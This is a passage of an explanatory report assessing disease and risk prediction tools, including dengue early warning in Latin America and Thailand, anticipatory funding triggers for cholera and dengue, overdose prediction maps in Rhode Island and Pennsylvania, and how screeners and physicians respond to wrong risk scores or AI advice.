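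These are best-case results. For each municipality, the researchers tried 35 combinations of five cut-off years and seven lags, varied *z* from 1 to 4, and reported the settings with the highest sum of sensitivity and positive predictive value. With so many attempts, some settings will look good partly by luck. A stricter test would choose the settings using earlier years and score them on a later year. The sum also gives missed outbreaks and false alarms equal weight, whereas the cost-loss rule would weight them by their consequences. The study calls this tuning "calibration", but it did not check the stated probabilities.

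Because *z* varied, the definition of an outbreak also differed between municipalities. In Valledupar, the one municipality with high dengue levels, *z* was 1.1, and the sensitivity of 92%, specificity of 57% and positive predictive value of 67% imply that about 49% of weeks counted as outbreak weeks. In municipality 449, where dengue levels were low, *z* was 4 and the positive predictive value was 60%, and the figures imply that only about 9% of weeks were outbreak weeks. An alarm therefore raised the probability of an outbreak from 49% to 67% in Valledupar and from 9% to 60% in municipality 449. An officer in Valledupar learned much less from an alarm, even though more of the alarms there were correct.

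The weather data were another weakness. The researchers had only state-level figures, so every municipality in a state had the same temperature and rainfall. For the four municipalities in Bolívar, the data showed no rain in any week of 2020. A whole year without rain in a tropical coastal state looks much more like missing data recorded as zero than like the drought the study discusses. Anyone living in Bolívar could have spotted the error, which the software had no way to detect. For two of the four municipalities, 2020 was still the best-scoring cut-off year, which suggests that the predictions depended mostly on season and temperature.

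### Mexico and Thailand

In 2017, 20 priority districts in Mexico were using the tool, and 11 of them had alarms. Only two of the 11 went on to have outbreaks. Sanchez Tejeda and colleagues cite a positive predictive value of 68% from past data in Mexico and Colombia. At that rate, seven or eight of the 11 districts would be expected to have outbreaks.

The other nine alarms may have been false, or the districts may have prevented the outbreaks. Benitez-Valladares and colleagues think the outbreaks were prevented, because the nine districts did far more mosquito control. After the alarm, teams in the nine districts treated breeding sites at about 4.5% of households, against 0.3% in the two outbreak districts. However, the figures were already 4.9% and 0.3% before the alarm, and in four of the nine districts this work became less intense afterwards. The comparison therefore supports steady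 routine control better than responding to alarms. Both outbreak districts were also in the state of Nuevo León, where a local factor, such as a change in the dominant strain of the virus, could have caused both outbreaks.

The paper says it does not assess whether EWARS averts outbreaks, although its abstract describes districts that responded promptly as having "successful records of outbreak prevention". A trial that randomly assigned districts to receive the alarms or not could distinguish prevented outbreaks from false alarms. In 2018, Mexico decided to build the tool into its national surveillance system without such a trial.

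By 2023, weekly predictions were being published for 137 priority localities. Sanchez Tejeda and colleagues describe difficulties that had little to do with the model. Three institutions held the case, mosquito and weather data on separate systems. Many localities had no fixed weather station, so the team recruited a climatologist and used data from a US government weather model. Acceptance of the tool varied among both national and local users, and COVID-19 drew staff away. Case figures arrive about two weeks late on average, so a local officer who checks an alarm against the latest cases is comparing it with the situation about two weeks earlier.

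Thailand tried EWARS-csd in one district, Mueang Nakhon Nayok, in June 2024. For *The Early Warning and Response System for Dengue Outbreaks in Thailand*, Sirijantradilok, Niramitsantipong and Kroeger (2025) interviewed 13 people about the pilot, who reported less unnecessary control work but more work entering data and recording activities. The researchers concluded that data entry would have to be automatic before the tool could be used nationwide. Hussain-Alkhateeb and colleagues found that health officers in the earlier trial in Brazil, Malaysia and Mexico had similarly asked for easier access to weather data. The Thai interviews are useful evidence about workload but weak evidence about outbreaks. One pilot can't show whether the control work that staff skipped was unnecessary, and Kroeger, who also co-wrote the Mexican evaluation, helped to develop the tool.

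### From forecasts to supplies

Clark's *New Dashboard Helps Predict and Plan for Disease Outbreaks* describes a newer dashboard, the Disease Incidence and Resource Estimator (DIRE), that also estimates what a response would require. The University of California San Diego built DIRE with UNICEF and the company New Light Technologies, and it covers dengue and malaria in Peru and Brazil. Users click on a place to see projected cases for the current month and the next two, along with the vaccine doses, fumigation kits and staff it would need and their cost. The map flags places where the prediction is less certain. According to OSGeo's *Dengue Geospatial Prediction Tools for Epidemic Response and Resource Allocation* (2025), the dengue forecasts combine several machine-learning models, including two types of neural network.

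DIRE provides *C*, the cost of acting in the cost-loss rule, which many agencies would otherwise have to guess. The officer still has to estimate the loss and how much of it the supplies would prevent. An order for exact quantities can also hide the uncertainty in the forecast behind it, which might range from 100 to 900 cases.

The expected number is often the wrong amount to order. By the cost-loss rule, an extra kit is worth buying if the chance of needing it exceeds its cost divided by the loss from not having it. If that ratio is 20%, the officer should keep buying until the chance of running short falls to 20%, which usually means ordering well above the expected number. The officer therefore needs to see the full range of the forecast beside the shopping list. DIRE was still in a soft launch when Clark described it, and there was no evidence yet of how its estimates had affected a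 response.

### Triggers agreed in advance

People using EWARS can ignore the recommended response. Humanitarian agencies have tried to remove that freedom through anticipatory action, in which an agency and its donors agree on a trigger, measures and a budget before any emergency, and the money is released once data meet the trigger. Alcayna, Kellerhaus and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating anticipatory action in disease outbreak preparedness and response*, argue that this can save the days or weeks that organisations otherwise spend making decisions and raising funds.

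Experience with the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) supports them. In *Cholera and the Case for Anticipatory Action*, Katch quotes the fund's head as saying that it often released cholera money at the peak of an epidemic. In Nigeria in 2021, the fund allocated $6 million after cases had passed 85,000. A fixed rule also protects officials from pressure. A minister worried about the tourist season can press an officer to wait another week, but would find it harder to rewrite an agreement that donors have already signed.

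*Acting Ahead of Epidemics* (2026), guidance from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, describes one such rule, the fund's cholera trigger in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each week, analysts grade suspected cases, deaths and cases per head in every health zone by how fast each figure is rising and how it compares with past data. If at least one of the three figures stays at the top grade for three consecutive weeks, and the zone has at least one confirmed case, the fund releases $750,000.

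An earlier version of the rule triggered a payout for Nyiragongo, in the east of the country, in January 2023. Katch reports that teams responded to 85% of suspected cases within 24 hours, and that 0.27% of patients in the targeted zones died, well under the 1% that health agencies consider acceptable. Cases in the surrounding provinces fell between February and May. The fund had paid out three more times by May 2025.

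This account comes from the office that runs the scheme, and its figures on speed are the most convincing part. Cholera outbreaks also subside without special funding, and a trigger that requires three unusually bad weeks will often fire near a peak. Better testing may also have lowered the death rate by adding mild cases to the total.

The rule also triggers action later than the word "anticipatory" suggests. In a case study by the Feinstein International Center at Tufts University, an interviewee objects that once a trigger depends on confirmed cases, "that's response now". OCHA acknowledges the short lead time, but as of February 2026 it had not used outbreak forecasts as a trigger in any of its schemes. Its caution is understandable, since false alarms would use up money needed for real outbreaks. To reduce the loss from false alarms, OCHA chooses measures that benefit people even if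 no outbreak follows. In the cost-loss example, if the campaign were worth $5,000 to residents even without an outbreak, its net cost would fall to $15,000 and the threshold would fall from 20% to 15%.

Automatic release makes bad data more dangerous, because a trigger cannot distinguish a real rise in cases from a laboratory clearing its backlog. The Congolese rule guards against some errors by requiring a confirmed case, which proves that cholera is present but not that it is increasing. A fixed rule does not remove politics entirely either. The government supplies the weekly figures, so an official could delay them to prevent a payout or inflate them to cause one. A case trigger is useless where figures are very late. LSHTM's *First global early warning system dengue launches* (2026) puts the delay in national dengue data at two to six months.

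### A dengue trigger in Sri Lanka

The Sri Lanka Red Cross Society has a trigger for dengue itself. The *Simplified Early Action Protocol* (2025) from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) set aside about 220,000 Swiss francs to help 16,000 people in five districts. Almost two-thirds of the money was for training and supplies before any warning. The remaining 77,140 francs would pay for early action, with a lead time of two to four weeks.

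Dengue caseloads reached the trigger on 2 June 2026, which released the funding automatically, according to IFRC's *Simplified Early Action Protocol Activation* (2026). Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action for Dengue Prevention in Sri Lanka* lists clean-up campaigns, school activities and household visits among the measures. These are all cheap and do no harm if the alarm is false.

The plan covered 23 high-risk zones that the Red Cross had identified during its preparations. IFRC reports that the outbreak soon spread to another 35 high-risk zones in the same five districts, so the original list contained only 40% of the eventual total. A national mosquito control campaign began in 14 districts on 8 June. By mid-July, the Sri Lanka Red Cross Society (2026) had launched a larger response with separate emergency funding.

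The trigger started work quickly, but it could not redirect that work when the map changed. In June, the Red Cross needed someone with the authority and money to add zones immediately, while the automatic payment went ahead in the first 23 zones. Nobody can tell from these reports how many cases the early measures prevented.

Officials need the opposite power, to stop a payment, when the data are bad. An agency could give a named officer 48 hours to block a release, but only if the officer identified a specific fault in the data, such as a year of rainfall recorded as zero. If the officer did nothing, the money would go out. This would let the officer catch an obvious error without allowing a heavy workload or a minister's nervousness to delay the response indefinitely.

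## Overdose risk maps in Rhode Island and Pennsylvania

Mexico built dengue alarms into its national system without a trial that could tell prevented outbreaks from false alarms. Researchers in Rhode Island ran such a trial for drug overdoses. Their project, PROVIDENT (Preventing Overdose using Information and Data from the Environment), uses machine learning to predict which neighbourhoods are most at risk of overdose deaths in the next six months. From November 2021 to August 2024, the team showed its predictions to three community organisations that give sterile syringes, test strips and naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, to people who use drugs. Staff could use the predictions to decide where to send outreach workers and supplies.

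The team randomly assigned each of Rhode Island's 39 municipalities to an intervention group or a control group. Staff saw predictions only for neighbourhoods in the intervention group. Both groups kept their existing services and the health department's usual overdose data, so the trial tested what the predictions added.

### One neighbourhood in five

Before the trial, the researchers and Rhode Island's health department agreed that the model had to pick out 20% of the state's neighbourhoods that would contain at least 40% of its overdose deaths. The health department chose 20% because local organisations could realistically prioritise about that many. A neighbourhood means a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 residents, and the state has 809 populated ones.

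The model met the target in a test on deaths from July 2020 to June 2021, with 44.1% of them occurring in the neighbourhoods it selected. Choosing the neighbourhoods with the most past deaths would have captured 36.2%, so the model captured about eight more of every 100 deaths.

Halifax, Allen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the predictive performance of different data sources to forecast overdose deaths*, report an average of 179 overdose deaths in Rhode Island every six months from 2019 to 2021. A model that just met the target would place about 72 of these in the 162 priority neighbourhoods and 107 in the other 647. Priority neighbourhoods would average 2.7 times as many deaths as the others, but at least 90 of the 162 would still have none in the six months. An outreach worker who knows of no deaths in a priority neighbourhood can therefore infer very little from that about whether the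 model was right to choose it.

The researchers also required the model to choose at least one neighbourhood in every municipality. This gave each town in the intervention group somewhere to act and reassured the health department that a few cities with many overdoses would not receive all the resources. However, the riskiest neighbourhood in a town with few overdoses could displace a more dangerous one in Providence. This hardly matters to an organisation that works in a single town and needs to know where to start there, but it could mislead one that sends a van around the whole state.

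A much simpler model might have done almost as well. Halifax and colleagues found that linear models using census data and one other data source performed about as well as models using all six. The original PROVIDENT model is written in two programming languages and takes a lot of computing to train, so many local health departments would be unable to use it.

### What outreach staff saw

The *PROVIDENT Web Tool User Guide* (Krieger, Reichley and Basta, 2023) tells staff that the tool is "like a weather forecast, but for overdose". Unlike most weather forecasts, though, the PROVIDENT map didn't show probabilities. It highlighted priority neighbourhoods, left the others in the intervention group plain, and covered the control group's towns with light lines to show that they had no predictions. Staff couldn't tell from the map whether a neighbourhood had barely made the top 20%, had one of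 the highest predicted risks in the state, or was included only because its town needed a priority neighbourhood.

Clicking on a neighbourhood opened a panel of statistics. In one example in the guide, a neighbourhood in the city of Cranston has 11% unemployment, compared with 6% in a typical Cranston neighbourhood and 4% in a typical Rhode Island one. The panel covered conditions that the team considered important for understanding overdose risk, but it did not show how much each had contributed to the prediction. A user could easily conclude that the model had selected a neighbourhood because of high unemployment when recent overdoses had contributed more.

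Red dots marked the places people visited most, based on mobile phone data. Staff could also fill in two forms for any neighbourhood, highlighted or not, so they could record local knowledge that the model lacked. One form was an assessment of what they knew about the neighbourhood, such as its services and the obstacles to outreach, and the other was a plan for working there.

A map of predicted overdoses could also draw police to the neighbourhoods it marks. In the test on 2020–21 data, the model selected about half of the state's urban neighbourhoods with a non-White majority and 5% of those with a White majority. Everyone with access to the dashboard had to sign an agreement not to share its contents with law enforcement. *Transforming data for harm reduction progress* (Marshall, Yedinak and colleagues, 2023) also lists ethical concerns about using a prediction to move urgently needed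 resources as a main challenge of the project.

### Where users clicked

The model made predictions for the control group too, but the dashboard hid them. This let the researchers compare neighbourhoods with equal predicted risk that differed mainly in whether users could see the prediction. In *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, Skinner, Neill and colleagues counted the neighbourhoods that at least one of 36 users had clicked on in each of five prediction periods.

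| Period | Clicked, highlighted | Clicked, high risk but hidden | Clicked, not highlighted | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 – Jun 2022 | 91.6% | 52.2% | 39.9% | 1.67 (1.31–2.14) |
| Jun – Nov 2022 | 28.7% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 2.20 (1.00–4.86) |
| Nov 2022 – Jul 2023 | 61.1% | 43.3% | 21.8% | 1.29 (0.93–1.78) |
| Jul – Dec 2023 | 54.2% | 22.7% | 9.9% | 2.41 (1.50–3.86) |
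| Dec 2023 – Jul 2024 | 31.5% | 32.9% | 32.4% | 0.97 (0.67–1.42) |

The ratio compares highlighted neighbourhoods with hidden ones, after adjusting for differences such as poverty, past clicks and recent non-fatal overdoses. In the fourth period, for example, users were 2.41 times as likely to click on a high-risk neighbourhood if the map highlighted it. The "not highlighted" column covers the rest of the intervention group.

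Highlighting neighbourhoods clearly drew users' attention to them at first, and again in late 2023. By the last period it had no detectable effect, although Skinner and colleagues write in one passage that they found an association in every period. Users clicked on 281 neighbourhoods across the state in the last period, up from 162 in the one before, but they no longer favoured the highlighted ones. A loss of interest in the dashboard therefore does not fully explain the change.

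Of the 132 unhighlighted neighbourhoods that users in the intervention group clicked on, 111 had never been priorities. The researchers suggest that some users kept returning to earlier priorities, but that can explain only a small part of the pattern. There were only 36 users, and a single click was enough to count, so one person exploring the map could have produced much of the pattern.

Highlighting some neighbourhoods also drew attention away from others. In the fourth period, users in the intervention group clicked on 9.9% of the unhighlighted neighbourhoods, while users in the control group, who saw no predictions, clicked on 22.5% of the lower-risk neighbourhoods. A priority list is meant to direct attention, but more than half of overdose deaths happen outside the priority areas. Staff who assumed that an unhighlighted area was safe would be making an omission error.

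### From a click to a visit

Clicks are a poor measure of whether anyone changed where they worked. Over the whole study, users clicked on 630 neighbourhoods but submitted forms for only 84. A form did not have to lead to a visit, since the guide's examples of suitable goals include checking out a new area and trying to form new relationships. The guide also asks staff to log in at least once a month to create an assessment or goal, so they may sometimes have used the map more to keep a promise to the researchers than because they needed it.

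In three focus groups held between April and June 2022, about six months after the launch, outreach staff explained how they chose where to go. Gray, Krieger and colleagues (2025) report in *Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers* that the 15 participants trusted information from people on the street first. One had worked in the field so long that a map seemed more useful for other people. Another said of the health department's existing maps of overdose hotspots that "we still go to the same places".

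People who used maps often valued them as confirmation. One participant said it was nice to see the data reflect a need the organisation had already noticed. Confirmation may be good for morale, but a prediction can improve outreach only if it sometimes sends people somewhere they would not otherwise have gone. One worker used the PROVIDENT dashboard in this way, looking up the five busiest places before visiting an unfamiliar area. But the benefit came from the phone data and would have been the same without a prediction.

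A participant in the same focus group recalled that overdoses in one community had unexpectedly passed the health department's threshold, in a specific area that PROVIDENT had already highlighted. Gray and colleagues present this as a sign of the tool's accuracy. The match is encouraging, but some matches would occur by chance because every town in the intervention group had at least one highlighted neighbourhood. People also remember matches more easily than misses.

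Workload was probably as important as trust, because workers with no spare time cannot visit new neighbourhoods even if the map is accurate. Participants described doing several jobs at once, grieving for clients who had died, and lacking computers. The researchers had offered about ten hours of training, paid the organisations for attending, and supplied iPads, but a fourth organisation still dropped out before the focus groups because it had moved staff to other services.

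Staff elsewhere have also struggled to use overdose data in their decisions. Salvi, Holladay and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Population Data Use in Overdose Fatality Reviews*, observed 26 meetings in Indiana at which county teams reviewed individual deaths and recommended ways to prevent more. The teams had a dashboard showing how many people who died of overdoses had recently been in jail, visited an emergency department or had other contact with services. Two members of each team had been invited to a two-day training course, yet the teams consulted the dashboard only 10 times, all in two meetings, and missed 114 opportunities to use it. The dashboard made no predictions, so distrust of forecasts could not explain why the teams rarely used it.

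The Indiana teams preferred detailed accounts of individual lives and their own knowledge of the county. They also had little time, and trained members left. Some of the 114 lookups would probably have changed nothing, but the data could be useful when someone consulted them. In one county, 37% of people who died had been booked into jail in the previous year, compared with 25% across the state. The team recommended teaching people in jail that their tolerance to drugs would be different after release.

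To find out whether predictions change outreach, a study would have to record where staff planned to work before they saw the map and where they worked afterwards. Outreach workers in Rhode Island already collect data on the services they provide. Matching those records to neighbourhoods would show whether supplies and visits went to the areas the map highlighted. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a planned trial that addresses a similar question for doctors. It will compare usual care with a risk flag alone and with a flag plus prompts to make or justify a choice.

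### Priority areas that moved

Staff who followed the map would have had to move often. In *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services*, Skinner, Goedel and colleagues (2025) traced 809 neighbourhoods through all six sets of predictions that the team made during the trial. Each neighbourhood could be on or off the list each time, so there were 64 possible sequences, and 60 of them occurred.

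Only 7.9% of neighbourhoods were on the list every time. Another 18.7% were on it in several periods, and 73.4% were on it rarely or never. Because each list covered 20% of neighbourhoods, about 60% of the neighbourhoods on any one list were not on every list.

The researchers conclude that updated predictions could identify neighbourhoods with emerging needs. But one or two overdoses could move a neighbourhood near the cut-off onto or off the list. From 2016 to mid-2020, the median neighbourhood had one overdose death. The team could check whether neighbourhoods that had just joined the list later had more deaths than those that had just left it, to tell a real change in risk from noise.

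The distinction matters because some services take longer to set up than others. Skinner, Neill and colleagues see the predictions as a guide for slower decisions, such as where to start a syringe service or route a van, while the health department's alerts about sudden spikes require an immediate response. A syringe service that takes five months to open would be a poor choice for a neighbourhood that drops off the list after six months. It would make more sense in one of the 64 or so neighbourhoods that never left the list, although outreach workers probably already knew about most of those.

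### What the trial could find

The trial ended in August 2024, and its results appeared on the US trial registry (NCT05096429) on 9 April 2026. The copy of the registry entry on the website Syfrah (2021) defines the main outcome but does not include the overdose figures. *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026), an announcement by the Australian research centre NDARC of a webinar on the trial, has no figures either, so neither page shows whether the predictions reduced overdoses.

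The researchers' outcome measure adds fatal overdoses to non-fatal opioid overdoses attended by an ambulance, per 10,000 residents. If a bystander saves someone with naloxone and then calls an ambulance, the overdose is counted as non-fatal instead of fatal, and the total stays the same. Outreach that encouraged more people to call an ambulance could raise the total while saving lives. The number of deaths alone would therefore be at least as informative as the combined figure.

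If the trial found no difference between the groups, weak predictions would be only one possible cause. The model's advantage over a list of past deaths was modest and may have shrunk as the drug supply changed. Alternatively, the predictions may have been good but staff carried on as before, which is plausible given the focus groups and the small number of forms. In that case, readers could learn almost nothing about the model's accuracy from the result.

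It may also be that staff followed the map but the services they brought prevented few overdoses. Another US trial, the HEALing Communities Study, helped communities adopt measures such as distributing naloxone and treating opioid addiction with medication. NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period* reports that many communities put such measures in place. It gives opioid death rates of 47.2 per 100,000 people with the programme and 51.7 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjustment, the data were compatible with anything from 24% fewer deaths to 9% more.

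A trial can also be too small to detect a real benefit. The model's priority areas contained 7.9 more of every 100 deaths than areas chosen from past deaths would have. Suppose outreach moved to half of these extra areas and prevented a fifth of the deaths wherever it went. Overall deaths would fall by 7.9% × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.8%. No trial with 39 municipalities could reliably detect that. *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths*, a later analysis of all overdose deaths in the HEALing study, could not distinguish even an 8% reduction from chance and calls for studies able to detect smaller effects.

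A favourable result would also need careful interpretation, because the same three organisations worked in both groups of municipalities. If a worker skipped a shift in a control town to visit a highlighted neighbourhood, overdoses might fall in that neighbourhood and rise in the control town. The intervention group would then look better even if overdoses had not fallen across the state.

### A prescription model in Pennsylvania

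PROVIDENT's dashboard gave staff little idea why the model had selected a neighbourhood. Rx RiskMap, a prototype in Pennsylvania, offered much more explanation. For *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) showed it to 11 officials from three county health departments in group discussions lasting 30 to 45 minutes. The study is evidence of what the officials wanted and doubted, but none of them used the prototype to make a real decision, so it isn't evidence of how they would behave.

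The underlying model uses Pennsylvania's prescription monitoring database, which records every prescription for a controlled drug, to estimate each patient's risk of a fatal opioid overdose within six months. The developers began with 222 variables and kept 20, including age, gender and details of patients' opioid prescriptions. In validation, the model ranked patients well by risk, with an AUROC of 0.861.

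Rx RiskMap turns these scores into a map. For each week, it averages the scores of patients in each ZIP code area or county and multiplies the result by 10,000, so officials can read it as expected deaths per 10,000 patients. It can also show the share of local patients who are among the riskiest 10% in the state. To protect privacy, the map leaves out weekly averages for areas with fewer than 20 patients.

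The score can be read as a number of expected deaths only if the model is well calibrated, and the AUROC does not measure calibration. About 12 in 10,000 patients died in the data used to develop the model, compared with about four in 10,000 in the validation data. Part of that difference may come from how the developers assembled the two groups, but a model that learned the higher rate could still predict about three times as many deaths as occurred in the second group. Also, even if the model ranks patients well, their average scores may not rank ZIP code areas well.

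Officials can select areas on the map, compare them with each other or with the state average, and move a slider to see other weeks. A chart shows how much each important variable raised or lowered an area's score, using a method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). In a simplified example where the average score is 4 and an area scores 7, the chart might attribute +2 to higher opioid doses, +1.5 to cash payments and −0.5 to patients' ages, which add up to the difference of 3. Another panel lists the variables that have changed most since the previous week and shows whether the change came from new, departing or existing patients.

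### What the officials wanted it for

The officials liked the maps. None of the three departments had predictive models, and state reports on prescriptions could reach them months late. One official said the tool offered more than anything else the department had from the same database. The officials mostly imagined using it to persuade others, such as local government, hospitals and the police, by showing them where help was needed. One also mentioned using it for prevention and outreach where the department expected many overdoses.

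The officials were less sure about the score itself. One from the smallest county said it only identified places the department already knew about. Others wanted to compare an area with its own past or with the rest of the county, because a county with high risk throughout would look uniformly bad against the state average. One wanted a threshold tied to a specific action, which would be easier to explain to partners. ZIP code areas were also a problem, since some cross county boundaries and few match the areas departments use to allocate resources.

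The explanations confused some officials. One noticed that opioid dose, which ought to raise risk, had a negative value in some areas. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that people may already be managing the risk from high doses. A simpler possibility is that patients in those areas took lower doses than average, which would pull the score down. Another official asked why the score had not fallen when the most important variable had improved. Other variables may also have changed, and the score is an average over many patients.

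That official also asked what the department would need to do to change the score. The department cannot learn this from the chart, which shows how the model uses each variable, not what causes overdoses. If cash payments predict overdoses because people already in trouble tend to pay in cash, banning cash payments would lower the score without making anyone safer.

### An epidemic outside the database

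The officials' main objection was that the model assessed the wrong people. When the developers began, prescription opioids were a leading cause of overdose deaths in Pennsylvania. Since then, illicit fentanyl and mixtures of opioids with stimulants have caused a growing share. One official said that "people aren't dying for the same reason as they were 5-10 years ago". Another pointed out that people who receive no medical care or prescriptions may be at greater risk, but they do not appear in the database.

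Updating the model would solve only part of this problem. The database already records prescription stimulants, so the developers could add them and retrain the model. They could not add a variable for fentanyl bought on the street by people who have never had a prescription. Officials suggested adding local police and ambulance data, but each county collects it differently, which makes it hard to use in a statewide model.

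Evidence from Rhode Island suggests that prescription data can still be useful. Halifax and colleagues tested models on deaths in 2021, well into the fentanyl era, and found that models using both census and prescription data met PROVIDENT's targets on average. Prescriptions for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, may show where many people are addicted, even if they die from other drugs. Sivaraman and colleagues also cite research in which prescription-based risk scores correlated with overdose deaths from non-prescription drugs.

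The important difference between the two states is that Rhode Island's models predicted all accidental overdose deaths in a neighbourhood, while Pennsylvania's model learned from deaths among people with prescriptions. Rhode Island's models could therefore learn to use prescriptions as a sign of wider drug problems. Pennsylvania's map averages risk over people with prescriptions alone. An invented example with two ZIP code areas of equal population shows how much this could mislead an official.

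| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the database | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Average score (expected deaths per 10,000 patients) | 10 | 5 |
| Expected deaths among patients | 3 | 1 |
| Expected deaths among everyone else | 1 | 8 |
| All expected deaths | 4 | 9 |

The map would show area A as twice as risky as area B, although B will have more than twice as many deaths. An official who asked why A scored higher might learn that its patients took higher doses and more often paid in cash. Even if that explanation were accurate, the official would still send the naloxone to the wrong place. SHAP divides the model's score among its inputs, so it can't account for the eight deaths among people the model never scored. A detailed, accurate explanation could even make the official more confident in the map, a danger that experiments on AI advice have also found.

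An area's average score could also fall as the danger of overdose rises. Suppose a doctor stops prescribing opioids to a patient, who then turns to street fentanyl. After six months without a prescription, the tool would count that person as a departing patient. If their score was above average, the area's average would drop, and the panel of weekly changes would correctly show that the drop came from patients leaving. A health department aiming to lower the score would record this as progress.

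Officials could detect the problem, without understanding the model, by checking each year what share of the people who died of overdoses had a recent prescription in the database. If the share fell from 60% to 30%, the map would miss most of the people who died, even if the model still ranked the patients in the database as accurately as before. The developers had already linked prescriptions to death records to build the model, so they could display this share beside the score.

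## Wrong risk scores and the people who check them

The Pennsylvania officials who doubted Rx RiskMap never had to make a decision with it, but staff at a child-welfare hotline in the same state made thousands of real decisions with a tool that sometimes showed them the wrong score. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the risk to children whom a caller has reported as possibly abused or neglected. Although it doesn't predict disease, the staff who use it are in much the same position as a health officer with a map of risky districts. They have a score, some information it leaves out, and too few investigators to visit everyone.

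### A fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County has used its child welfare screening tool since 2016, according to its Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. Both use government records, such as those of a family's earlier contact with child welfare and the courts. The call worker sees a single score from 1 to 20, which is the highest that either model gives to any child in the case. If the removal score reaches 18, the screen also shows an alert labelled "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to send an investigator.

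After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. The county made the fault public, which allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to compare the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have shown. Their analysis excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and families with an open investigation, leaving 11,802 referrals. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was right.

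Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and to about 30% of the rest. The investigations mostly supported these decisions. Afterward, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated these cases much like correctly scored ones. They investigated 57% of cases with a mistaken alert, compared with 66% of all cases with an alert, so they may have partly resisted the mistakes. A second analysis in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) compared cases with mistaken alerts to cases of similar true risk that had no alert, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation.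 Workers seemed more likely to investigate when a mistaken alert appeared, and those investigations led to services less often. This is only a hint of automation bias, because there were just 41 cases with mistaken alerts.

### Had the screeners noticed anything?

The study found that workers' decisions followed the true risk more closely than the displayed score. This doesn't show that anyone noticed a wrong score, because a worker who ignored the tool and judged each call on its merits would have produced the same pattern.

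Workers paid some attention to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that should have had an alert, up from 58% before. But in the 2022 analysis, the alert accounted for the change, and workers' decisions overall were no more closely linked to the score than before they could see it. They may have resisted wrong scores partly because they gave the score little weight. If so, staff who trusted their tool more would have been more likely to follow wrong scores caused by the same fault.

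The fault also did not affect scores at random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict which scores were wrong from other facts about the case, so the underestimated families may have differed from the rest in ways that were obvious over the telephone. Nobody could reproduce the fault to check this. The evidence that workers were right comes only from families they chose to investigate, so it does not cover children they wrongly left alone.

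### What the screeners could still see

Access to the original records was probably the most useful protection. Workers had the caller's account and could open the county's data system, which held the correct family history even when the tool counted it as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. That question matters for any agency that replaces its case tables with a risk map, because within a few years most of its reviewers may never have worked without one.

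Allegheny's screen showed the score without the reasons for it. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, since a worker who saw "previous referrals: 0" beside a thick file would have known something was wrong. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the file.

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built such a list, described in *Sibyl*, for screeners in Colorado who used a similar score. They first watched 19 screeners discuss past referrals in three teams. The teams often disregarded the score when it conflicted with their intuition. One team said a high score had made them look again at the family's history. Another said they did not know enough about what the score meant to use it.

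The researchers then designed several displays and tested them with 13 screeners, who completed 73 case reviews. In 91.8% of reviews, screeners found it helpful to see a list of the factors that had raised or lowered the score. (A news article by Zewe (2021), *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, reports this as more than 90% of screeners rather than of reviews.) A tool for testing what would happen if a fact about the family changed was helpful in only 16.4% of reviews, and a general ranking of the model's most important factors was helpful in none. Screeners usually had five to ten minutes for each case and wanted information about the family they were reviewing rather than about the model.

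The screeners also objected to a display of similar past cases, because they worried it would lead them to judge a family by what had happened to others. Some of the factors in the chart confused them. One screener could not believe that a child was safer because both parents' dates of birth were missing, as the chart seemed to suggest. The missing dates may well have lowered the model's score, but reviewers should question such an odd input.

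The reason screeners gave most often for trusting the model in a particular case was that its score matched their intuition. An explanation that mainly reassures people who already agree cannot correct many errors. Zytek and colleagues used artificial data for the factors and did not measure whether decisions improved, so their study is good evidence of what screeners wanted but does not show that Sibyl made them more accurate.

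### Clinicians who followed wrong advice

In an experiment, unlike in the Allegheny study, researchers can choose which advice is wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

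That average includes three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

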